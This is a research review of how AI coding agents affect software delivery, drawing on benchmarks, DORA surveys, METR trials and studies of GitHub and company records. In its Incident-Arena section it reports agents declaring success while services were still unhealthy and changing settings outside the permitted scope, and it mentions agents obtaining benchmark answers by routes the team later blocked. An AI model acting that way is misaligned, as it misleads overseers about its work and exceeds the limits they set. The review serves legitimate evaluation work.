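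The requirements were divided into 750 criteria, which experts in each area of the business checked. A language model then judged whether each patch met the criteria. Its verdicts on one model's patches matched a consensus of human annotators on 95.2% of the criteria.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78.1 out of 100, but it completely delivered only 6 of the 43 requests (14.0%). A gap this large is unsurprising, because a task has about 17 criteria on average and the agent has to meet all of them. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 17 in about one task in six.

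Missing or incomplete features and missing integration accounted for 72% of the credit the eight main models lost. Missing integration means a component exists but the rest of the program cannot use it, as when a developer writes a new payment method but never adds it to the checkout page. A test of that component alone would pass. Agents also did worse when the document left more for them to infer, averaging 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were implicit and 56.8 where more than half were. The number of changed lines or files made little difference to their scores.

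The team used the results to improve the company's own coding agent, whose benchmark score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 over three releases. During the rollout, between February and August, the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30.4 days to 14.0. A gain of less than four points does not obviously explain why delivery time fell by half. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers give no figures for failures after release.

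### The same task several times

Most scores come from one run per task, although an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run. Over five runs, A succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and B on about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A team could learn which tasks A cannot do and give them to people, but it would have to check all of B's work.

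Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 on every task, while Agent B would score 0.36 on any task it solved in four runs out of five.

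Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web searches, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They then calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because rare disasters could be obscured in an average.

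They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years while accuracy has risen steadily. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently lists scores from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 for reliability. The contrast is partly due to scale, since a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. The most accurate agent closes 76% of the gap between the least accurate agent's accuracy and a perfect score. The same two agents score 0.85 and 0.69 for reliability. That closes 52% of the gap, so reliability still lags, but by less than it does in the raw scores.

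An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing regularly. The least accurate agent does this, scoring 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85.

For a team short of reviewers, the most worrying score may be the one for discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Confidence ratings with no information would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which results to check. The best score on the tracker is 0.75.

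The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. The scores use a corrected consistency formula, because the earlier one treated every task with mixed results as completely inconsistent. The team also blocked three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA's questions.

PACE-Bench shows how an average can hide inconsistency in company code. Liu, Guan and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max three times on the 43 requests, and it scored 66.7, 65.4 and 65.4. But the model met different criteria each time. It met 68.4% of them in at least one run and only 33.2% in all three.

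### Parts and the finished project

Work can also meet its functional requirements and still be unusable. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) ran 27 model configurations once on each of 220 tasks, from data analysis to work in healthcare and finance. Of the 2,348 results that met every functional requirement, 113 (4.8%) failed anyway because of problems such as citations that nobody could verify. Every configuration did worst on the business scenarios, where the average pass rate was 18.5%.

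SQBench tasks are separate from each other. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry a project from the first briefing to final delivery. With 13 experts, they reconstructed 11 projects from real materials in fields such as finance, law, medicine and interior design, and divided them into 150 subtasks. The agent keeps its files throughout a project, so it has to build on its earlier work, including any mistakes. New documents and comments from simulated clients arrive during the project. A model grades each subtask when the agent submits it, then grades the full set of final files. Experts checked the model's decisions about the final files for three projects by one agent and agreed with 93% of them.

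All seven agents scored lower on final delivery than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5, the best, averaged 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on final delivery. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 63.7 on final delivery.

Several failures came from agents recording a change in one place but not in others. In a financial review, new feedback corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent recorded the correction in a note but left the old amount in the schedule used for the calculations. In an interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers. The agent noted the new requirement but still listed keeping the dressing table as a current decision. In an audit, all seven agents addressed a reviewer's points, but only four passed the check for making the resulting changes in related files.

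Final delivery is graded differently from the subtasks, so the gap of 11.3 to 18.5 points does not measure how much the work deteriorated. The final grading adds criteria, such as whether the files agree with each other and whether the client can act on them, and some serious failures set the whole score to zero. Even the grading of individual final files reuses only 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria. A better test of deterioration would grade each file on the same criteria twice, on submission and at the end.

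The agents did not simply get worse as the projects went on. In one project, Gemini 3.8 Flash's subtask scores ranged from 0 to 100, while Claude Opus 5's stayed between 82 and 100. Agents could also repair earlier mistakes. In a forensic project, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it had not submitted a required workbook. During the third subtask, it identified the omission and rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 transactions. It later earned the project's highest final score.

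Most of the projects consist of reports, contracts and spreadsheets, so they can't be used to test whether a program becomes harder to change when agents keep adding to it. A test of that would give an agent a long series of requests for one program, keep the code from each one, and track how much work each new request took and how often old features broke.

### Repairs that have to last

A patch can pass its tests and fail later, when the service restarts or traffic increases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' repairs to running services would last. Its 20 tasks used faults planted in three applications: a workplace chat system, online shop software and a business management program. Simulated traffic continued while the agent looked for the fault, and the agent had one hour to fix it.

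To pass, the repair had to keep the service within its normal limits for three minutes of traffic after the agent stopped. It also had to survive a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault, without damaging protected data or changing off-limits settings. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 64.3%, at one of its higher reasoning settings. Across all ten models and their settings, 1,948 of 3,000 trials failed. The table shows the reasons, which overlap.

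| What went wrong | Failed trials (of 1,948) |
|---|---|
| The planted fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 (42%) |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 (40%) |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 (39%) |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted scope | 448 (23%) |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 (16%) |

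In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution. A benchmark that checked only for those actions would have counted all of these trials as successes, but only 966 (59%) passed. In 340 of the others, the repair was correct but the service had not recovered, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, in many cases because it kept changing settings after fixing the problem.

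Among the benchmarks described here, Incident-Arena comes closest to DORA's idea of instability, because a repair that fails at the next restart would often force another unplanned deployment. But Fu and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so the pass rate measures how well agents repair incidents, not how often agents' own changes cause them. Thirteen of the 20 tasks also involve the chat system, which the researchers built for the benchmark, so the results may not apply to other services.

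### The case for task benchmarks

The best reason to leave the organization out of a benchmark is that it makes the agent's ability easier to measure. Suppose one agent works with a rested reviewer and another with an exhausted one. If the first team has fewer incidents, nobody can tell whether the agent or the reviewer was responsible. Barres and colleagues accept that tests of technical ability sometimes have to hold organizational conditions constant.

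Task benchmarks are also cheap to repeat. Based on the average costs that Fu and colleagues report, their 3,000 trials cost about $7,400 in model fees, excluding servers and the work of building the tasks. They ran each of the 20 incidents 150 times from the same starting point. A company could not repeat a real outage this way, because it would not accept the disruption and its staff would already know the solution the second time.

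Repeating the same tasks makes it easier to find out why an agent fails. The Alibaba team, for example, traced some of its agent's integration failures to files the agent had never retrieved. The team then changed how the agent finds relevant code and reran the same 43 requests. A company that saw only a rise in incidents would have had trouble identifying that cause.

A task score can help a team choose between agents even when it overstates the quality of the finished work. In DeliverBench, agents ranked in a broadly similar order on subtasks and on final delivery. An agent that can't fix a bug in an isolated test environment is also unlikely to do better in a company where other work is going on at the same time.

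Careful developers limit what they claim for their benchmarks. Sun states that SQBench does not estimate economic output, and METR says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. But many readers mistakenly treat a score as a forecast for an organization. According to Barres and colleagues, people often take benchmark results as evidence that AI can do entire jobs.

This defence is weaker once developers train for a benchmark, because the score then influences what agents become good at. Tuning an agent to pass tests doesn't reward reviewable code unless the score also depends on how easy the code is to review. FrontierCode's checklist addresses that problem without simulating an organization, so task-level evaluation can include some of the remedies.

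### Why a longer task is still a task

A benchmark is a task-level evaluation unless others change their work in response to the agent's and those changes affect the agent's later results. This is true even if the benchmark has hundreds of steps, weeks' worth of material and several simulated colleagues.

DeliverBench's simulated clients respond to what the agent submits, but they have no other projects, and their comments do not become more hurried as work piles up. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged two hours per project and scored 63.7, while Claude Opus 5 averaged ten and a half hours and scored 65.0. That difference in speed hardly matters in the benchmark, but in a company the faster agent could send five times as many projects to the same people for approval. Those people might then have to either let a long queue build up or review each project only briefly.

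Incident-Arena keeps traffic flowing during a repair, so the service reacts to what the agent does. It leaves out the other people who would normally be involved, such as a colleague who deploys another change halfway through. Because the test ends a few minutes after the agent stops, a repair that causes trouble a week later can still pass.

Doubling the number of tasks of the same difficulty is one way to tell the two kinds of evaluation apart. If SWE-bench Verified had 1,000 tasks instead of 500, an agent's expected score would stay the same, because the tasks are independent and nobody has to review the results. The same would be true if DeliverBench had 22 projects instead of 11, since the agent's work on one project has no effect on the next. But in the earlier review example, 20% more changes kept each change in review two and a half times as long.

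Making simulated colleagues more realistic would not be enough to make a benchmark system-level. If a simulated manager approves purchases but has no other work, the agent's requests cannot delay anyone. The manager would also need limited time, requests from other people, and a way to handle overload. Barres and colleagues also note that researchers do not yet know whether language models are valid stand-ins for people in such tests.

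In the online shop, an agent that submits twice as many fixes may change how carefully the reviewer reads each one. If a faulty fix gets through and locks out foreign customers, the team has to drop its plans for the next day, and the agent's next task is to repair its own mistake. None of the benchmarks described here tests an agent in a setting where its work affects later reviews and tasks.

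## What do surveys of software delivery find?

None of those benchmarks includes the people who review, release and repair an agent's work, but researchers can survey them about how their releases are going and how much they use AI. DORA, which runs the best-known survey of this kind, found in both 2024 and 2025 that people who relied more on AI also reported more instability, even though most respondents thought AI had made them more productive.

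### Who answers, and what DORA asks

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) describes an annual worldwide survey of people in technical and related jobs. For the 2025 edition, DORA collected 4,867 responses in June and July and interviewed another 78 people over the preceding year. It advertised the survey through blog posts, emails and social media, asked readers to pass it on, and recruited a panel to fill gaps in some industries and groups. About 29% of respondents were in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom, and 38% worked for technology companies. Because DORA did not draw a random sample, its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

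The survey has one question for each of DORA's five measures. DORA combines the three answers on throughput into one score and the two on instability into another. For the rework rate, respondents estimate what percentage of deployments in the past six months were unplanned and made to address a bug that users could see.

That question is broader than DORA's own definition, which requires an incident. If the online shop rushed out a release to fix a misaligned button, that release would count in the survey even though the shop had no incident.

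| Rate reported | Change fail rate (% of respondents) | Rework rate (% of respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2–4% | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 4–8% | 19.6 | 13.7 |
| 8–16% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 16–32% | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| 32–64% | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Over 64% | 5.9 | 7.3 |

Almost half of respondents (47%) put their rework rate above 16%. Some of these high rates may come from teams that rarely deploy. About 24% of respondents said their organization deploys once a month or less, or at most about six times in six months, so a single unplanned deployment would give them a rework rate of at least 17%.

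DORA measures AI adoption with three questions about the past three months: how often respondents turned to AI when they had a problem or task, how much they relied on it, and how much they trusted the quality of its output. None covers agents or how much code AI wrote. Respondents also answer these questions about themselves, but answer the delivery questions about a whole service or organization. If one developer in a team of ten uses AI heavily, the other nine still strongly influence how often releases fail.

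### From answers to an estimate

DORA first checks that people answer the questions in each group in similar ways, so that a single score can represent the group. It then estimates how the instability score differs between people with higher and lower AI adoption scores. It reports the result as a standardized effect, which uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, as the unit for both:

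standardized effect = difference in outcome, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of AI adoption.

If the standardized effect on instability is 0.1 and scores follow a bell curve, people with average AI adoption would on average be at the 50th percentile for instability. People whose adoption was one standard deviation higher, at about the 84th percentile, would on average be at the 54th percentile for instability, or the 58th if the effect were 0.2. These percentiles can't be converted into a number of failed deployments, because the instability score combines two rates on an artificial scale.

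Each estimate has an 89% credible interval, which has an 89% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. DORA chose 89% partly to show that the customary 95% is arbitrary. Its analysis also starts by assuming that the true effect is probably small, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a finding. In a worked example with simulated data on 500 people, the estimate is 0.20 and the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.26.

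The interval does not account for errors in the model's assumptions about what causes what. For example, a rich company might encourage AI use and also pay for thorough testing. Its employees would then report high AI adoption and low instability even if AI had no effect on releases. To avoid this, DORA compares people who are similar in role, organization, the service they work on and how their team works, but it can adjust only for differences it measured.

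The model also assumes that AI adoption affects delivery rather than the reverse. If the online shop's releases kept failing, its developers might start using AI to write urgent fixes, and instability would then be the cause of AI use. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by surveying each person only once.

Comparing teams with similar practices can hide part of AI's effect. DORA counts working in small batches as one of these practices. If AI led a team to release larger changes, and larger changes failed more often, comparing teams whose changes are the same size would miss that harm.

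DORA acknowledges some of these limits. It described its 2024 results as effects, but in 2025 it switched to describing differences between people, to avoid "false assurances" about the causes.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2024 results resemble the pattern in which individual tasks improve while the workflow gets worse. DORA (2024) estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 3.4% higher code quality, 3.1% faster code review and 1.3% faster approval, but also with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability.

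These differences are small. If they applied directly to the hypothetical team with 200 deployments and ten failures a month, it would have 197 deployments and between ten and eleven failures.

RedMonk suggested that the industry had sped up a step that was not the bottleneck. That could explain why throughput did not rise, but not why it fell. The faster reviews are some evidence that AI had not overloaded reviewers, unless respondents were thinking of how long a reviewer spends on a change rather than how long the change waits for review.

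| Outcome | With higher AI adoption, 2024 | With higher AI adoption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lower | Higher |
| Instability | Higher | Higher |
| Time spent on valuable work | Lower | Higher |
| Product performance | No clear difference | Higher |
| Code quality | Higher | Higher |

DORA shows its 2025 estimates on a chart without printing the values. The chart's axis ends at 0.20, so even the largest estimate is modest. DORA lists ten outcomes, starting with individual effectiveness and ending with the two for which it found no difference, burnout and friction. If the list is in order of size, instability has the second-largest association with AI adoption and throughput the seventh.

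DORA attributes the reversal in throughput to better tools and to people and organizations learning to use them. That is plausible, but DORA also designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025 and did not follow the same respondents from year to year. The 2024 estimate was close to zero, so a modest shift could have reversed it.

The result for instability is firmer because it had the same direction in both years. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to AI increasing the volume of changes, which causes trouble in teams without strong automated tests and fast feedback. DORA's survey cannot confirm this because it did not measure how many changes AI added. But heavier AI users rated their code as better. If they are right, the extra instability is more likely to come from the volume of changes, or from how teams check and release them, than from worse code.

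In the first PDF of the 2025 report, the summary says that 95% of respondents rely on AI, while the chapter on adoption says that 90% use it at work. The chapter also says that 5% of AI users do not rely on it at all, so the 95% is probably a share of AI users, not of all respondents. If so, about 86% of all respondents rely on AI at least a little. DORA's list of corrections does not mention the discrepancy. The corrections to the 2025 report mostly concern captions, labels and typing errors, and those to the 2024 report do not change its estimates for AI, throughput and instability.

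In June 2026, the latest annual report on DORA's list of research was the 2025 edition, whose respondents had answered the survey almost a year earlier.

### Does higher throughput make instability harmless?

A team might accept more failures if it could fix them almost immediately. If AI helped the online shop restore a broken checkout in two minutes, few customers would notice, and the engineer on call might not mind.

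DORA tested whether fast repairs make failures harmless by checking whether instability does less harm where AI adoption is higher. If they did, heavy AI users would report about as little burnout with unstable releases as with stable ones. Instability was still associated with more burnout and worse product performance, and DORA found no evidence that AI adoption weakens these links.

This is a reason to doubt that speed cancels out the harm, but speed could still offset part of it. Differences of this kind are harder to detect than a simple association, and DORA's chapter gives no estimate or interval for the test, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

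DORA also warns that instability can cancel out the gains from throughput, but its averages suggest this had not usually happened. Respondents with higher AI adoption reported better product performance and similar burnout, despite more instability. They might have reported even better performance if their releases had been more stable.

Individual teams can depart from these averages. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups based on similar answers. Two of the groups, together 40% of respondents, combined good throughput with low instability, so good throughput does not require high instability. A third group, 7% of respondents, had low throughput and high instability but strong product performance. Depending on the product, customers may tolerate considerable instability.

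### How much weight the answers can bear

Every figure in the survey comes from a person's memory or opinion. RedMonk doubts that developers can judge the performance of a whole product or team from their position. The questions about delivery are more factual, since a developer could look up how many releases failed. But DORA asks for approximate answers, and people remember dramatic outages more easily than uneventful releases.

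Enthusiasm for AI could also affect the answers, because people who like AI may rate everything about their work more favourably, including their code, productivity and team. That would inflate most of the positive results in DORA's list but make instability look lower, so enthusiasm is a less plausible explanation for the higher instability than for the better code quality. However, people who tend to choose high numbers on every question would report both more AI use and more failures, which could still produce the instability finding.

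The measure of AI adoption is harder to interpret because it includes trust. A developer whose AI-written change brought down the checkout page might trust AI less and so receive a lower adoption score. Some of the people with the worst experiences would appear as light users, and the survey would understate the link between AI adoption and instability. Trust might also lead people to check AI's work less carefully, which would make the link stronger.

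The main limitation for studying agents is that few respondents used them. DORA found that 61% never used AI in agent mode, which it defined as AI that works autonomously in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. Only 17% used it at least once a day. A broader definition of an agent would include any AI system that carries out a task over several steps, so some respondents who used AI for broad changes to a codebase may also have been using agents. Even so, DORA's results mostly describe chat assistants and code completion.

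Unlike a code-completion assistant, an agent can open many pull requests while its user does something else. The added volume might make instability worse, but agents can also run tests and fix some of their mistakes before anyone reviews the code. A survey from mid-2025 cannot show which effect is larger.

### Feeling faster and being faster

METR's 2025 trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. Random assignment made it unlikely that a difference in time came from developers choosing AI for the easier tasks.

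In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterward that AI had shortened them by about 20%.

DORA cites METR's trial as a reason for caution about its own mixed results. The trial bears most directly on the more than 80% of DORA's respondents who said that AI had increased their productivity. To judge this, they had to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI, and the developers in the trial got that same comparison badly wrong.

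To measure throughput and instability, DORA asks respondents only how delivery currently works, so they do not have to make that comparison. DORA then compares their answers with those of people who use AI less. METR's trial therefore does not show that answers about deployments are equally unreliable. The trial also did not measure instability, so changes written by developers who were slower might have failed more or less often after release.

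The 19% figure comes from a small and unusual group of developers using AI tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published its results in February 2026. Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

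METR regards even these results as unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut developers' pay, which may have changed who took part, and it had trouble measuring time when a developer ran several agents at once.

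METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, so it no longer treats the 19% slowdown in its first trial as a description of current tools. Self-reports are still worth checking against records, because the developers in that trial misjudged their speed on work they had just done.

### What software companies found in late 2026

More recent surveys come from companies that sell tools to developers. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one by JetBrains, which makes TeamCity, a system for building and testing software. The survey covered continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), the automated steps that build, test and release each change. JetBrains asked which CI/CD systems organizations use, where they run them, how they use AI in them, and what problems they have.

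Almost half of the surveyed organizations (48.8%) used AI for at least one task related to CI/CD, but only 8% ran AI directly as a step in a build or test. Teams that used AI said the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. They also had trouble tracking which changes came from AI and debugging the problems it introduced.

These answers fit the queue mechanism, in which more changes make each one wait longer for review. They differ from DORA's 2024 result, in which more AI use was associated with slightly faster reviews. Both could be right, since agents became more common between the two surveys. But JetBrains asked teams about the problems they see, while DORA compared people with different levels of AI use. A team can report problems with its reviews and still complete them faster than a team without AI.

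The second survey found the bottleneck later in the process. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, a company that specializes in using AI to find the causes of software faults. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), coding agents had sped up the writing of code, but debugging, understanding and maintaining it had become the main bottleneck.

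That result suits Undo, which would gain if companies saw debugging as their most urgent problem. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose which problems a survey asks about and which results to publicize. JetBrains has a similar interest in drawing attention to the systems that build and test code, although its finding about slow reviews promotes TeamCity less than Undo's finding promotes Undo's products.

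Both surveys found that writing code is no longer the slowest step for many teams. They differ on which step is slowest, perhaps because they covered different people and different parts of the work. In the online shop, a reviewer might name the queue of pull requests, while the engineer on call might name the hours spent tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. The shop would have to record how long changes spend at each step to find out which is slowest.

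A third survey suggests that developers' estimates of AI's benefit have fallen. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes research by Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking development work. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI, which is consistent with DORA's finding that friction did not vary with AI adoption. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI's output than developers did.

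Reported time savings could have fallen even if the tools remained just as useful. After a year or two with AI, developers may no longer remember how long the work took without it, so they count less time as saved. They may also have begun to subtract the hours they spend checking and repairing its output, in which case the lower figure could be the more accurate one.

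## Do faster coding tasks produce more finished software?

Researchers can study software delivery from work records instead of relying on developers' memories. Code-hosting sites log every commit and pull request, and ticketing systems log when a team finishes a piece of work. Two large studies used such records to compare growth in code with growth in finished software. Code grew much faster in both.

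The two large studies compare developers or firms that chose to adopt AI with others that had not adopted it at the time. A randomized trial would give better evidence of cause, but METR's second trial lost many developers who did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

### Six levels of output

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six levels: lines of code changed, files touched, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each level combines work from the level before it.

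"Projects" is the number of separate repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so a rise means that developers worked on more programs, not that they finished more. Of the six levels, the closest to finished software is a release, which is a packaged version of a program with a version number and a list of changes.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. An interactive agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent works on a whole task alone and submits a pull request.

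Demirer and colleagues dated each developer's first use of a tool by combining Microsoft's confidential records with public traces. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied subscription dates for GitHub Copilot, its AI coding product, and the number of requests each subscriber made to each Copilot tool. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers searched public repositories for a configuration file that the agent reads. Autonomous agents were easier to find because they open pull requests under recognizable names.

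### Matching adopters with developers from the year before

Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. A researcher who only compared their output before and after adoption would also credit the tool with the extra output from the busy period.

Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study to reduce this problem. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They then aligned the pairs by adoption week and compared how each person's output changed from its earlier average.

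Suppose an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 22, a rise of 120%. Over the same weeks of the previous year, the matched developer went from 10 to 11, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect for that pair is 110%.

The researchers matched adopters with developers from the previous year because, by 2025, many developers with no public trace of AI use were probably using it privately. Those who truly avoided it might have been less active for other reasons. This comparison assumes that, without AI, activity would have followed the same course in both years. Adopters and their matches did follow nearly the same trend in the 11 weeks before adoption.

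Output jumped in the first weeks after adoption, probably because people were experimenting, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30. To check the method, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no clear long-run effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, and Docker may have caused some of that rise because it can save developers time. Even if the whole 23% were an error of the method, most of the 109% effect of interactive agents on commits would remain.

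### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

| Level of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | +30% |

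Autocomplete increases commits by about 40%. The cumulative increase is about 140% when interactive agents are added and 180% with all three. However, all three together increase projects by only about 50% and releases by 30%.

The autocomplete estimates in these totals come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from developers who adopted agents in 2025, so the totals do not follow one group through all three generations of tools. Releases have no separate estimate for autonomous agents because those agents cannot publish releases themselves. If a developer publishes a release that contains an agent's work, it counts under interactive agents.

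Quartz (2026) compared the 741% rise in lines of code with the 20% rise in releases. That comparison exaggerates the gap because agents tend to write wordier code. Commits, which rose by 109%, are a fairer measure to compare with releases.

Even that figure overstates the growth in total commits, because it averages each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting each group by its previous output gives an increase of about 70% in total commits. Reviewers handle commits from all of a project's developers, so their load grew by less than the average percentage change.

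The release analysis also includes only 7,335 of the 57,377 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent in the commit analysis, because calculating a percentage change requires some releases before adoption and most developers had none. Developers who publish releases may be more active than average, and active developers gain less from AI, so the smaller group could explain part of the gap between the 109% rise in commits and the 20% rise in releases. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because even the most active quarter of developers increased their commits by three times the rise in releases.

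The results also differ by product. Among people who used Claude Code, commits rose by 199% and releases by 29%. Among users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, commits rose by 43% and 94%, respectively, but releases barely changed. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the tools or their users account for the difference.

### More apps but no more use

Released software may still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores to see whether people used the extra software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after years of decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

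The researchers then totaled the use of each month's new programs over their first three months, measured by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of ratings. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On Chrome, the share of new extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

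One explanation is that the additional apps were poor or that nobody had time to refine them. Another is that people have limited attention, and a good app is harder to find among 100,000 than among 40,000. The data are consistent with both explanations.

The store figures also leave out improvements to existing programs. If an agent repaired the postcode check in the online shop's app, more customers could pay, but the number of new apps and their downloads would not change. Flat use of new apps is therefore weak evidence about companies that mainly maintain existing software.

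### How much code can the later steps absorb?

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each level combines output from the level below with effort at the current level. For example, a person has to turn lines of code into a coherent commit, and several commits into a pull request. If AI speeds up only writing lines of code, the later levels still take the same human effort, which limits the gain.

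How much it holds back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the two have to be combined in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If output at one level grows by a factor of *A*, the fitted model gives

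growth factor at the next level = 1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula gives factors of 1.54 for files (measured 1.51), 1.30 for commits (measured 1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (measured 1.11), 1.13 for projects (measured 1.14) and 1.09 for releases (measured 1.10).

The formula also implies a ceiling. With an unlimited supply of code, *A*³ becomes so large that the first term disappears, and files increase by a factor of only 1.59. Four levels further up, releases increase by less than 10%. If the model is right, developers had already gained from autocomplete almost all the extra releases that faster typing could provide.

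Agents did better than that, with a 20% rise in releases. This makes sense if they also help at later levels. An interactive agent can summarize changes for a reviewer, and an autonomous agent assembles the pull request itself. That would also explain why pull requests rose more than commits with autonomous agents.

The model fits the five results well, but it has two adjustable numbers, so the fit is weak evidence of why the gains shrink. The researchers call the model highly stylized. If developers accept longer code from autocomplete than they would have typed, some of the drop in gains between lines and files comes from padding, not from a shortage of human effort.

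### Records from inside companies

Public repositories contain little of the code that companies write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses company records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The paper's 4 August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It links coding activity to calendars, AI use and Jira, which teams use to track issues.

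The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts in March and a similar firm in September. Between those months, the later adopter shows roughly what would have happened at the earlier one without agents. If monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 150 at the first firm and from 100 to 120 at the second, the estimated effect is the difference between the increases, or 30 pull requests a month. The full analysis combines many such comparisons.

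This works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that buying an AI tool involves security checks, legal approval and trials, and that these take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm could also hurry its purchase because a large product launch is coming. The estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the launch.

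In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues and epics (groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project) rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The researchers could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects on code, and only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

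The 20% rise in commits is far below the 109% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents alone. A firm counts as an adopter even if many of its developers ignore the new tool, which lowers the average. Also, Chen and Stratton's sample consists of people paid to write software, while many of the GitHub developers made less than one commit a week and could easily double their output.

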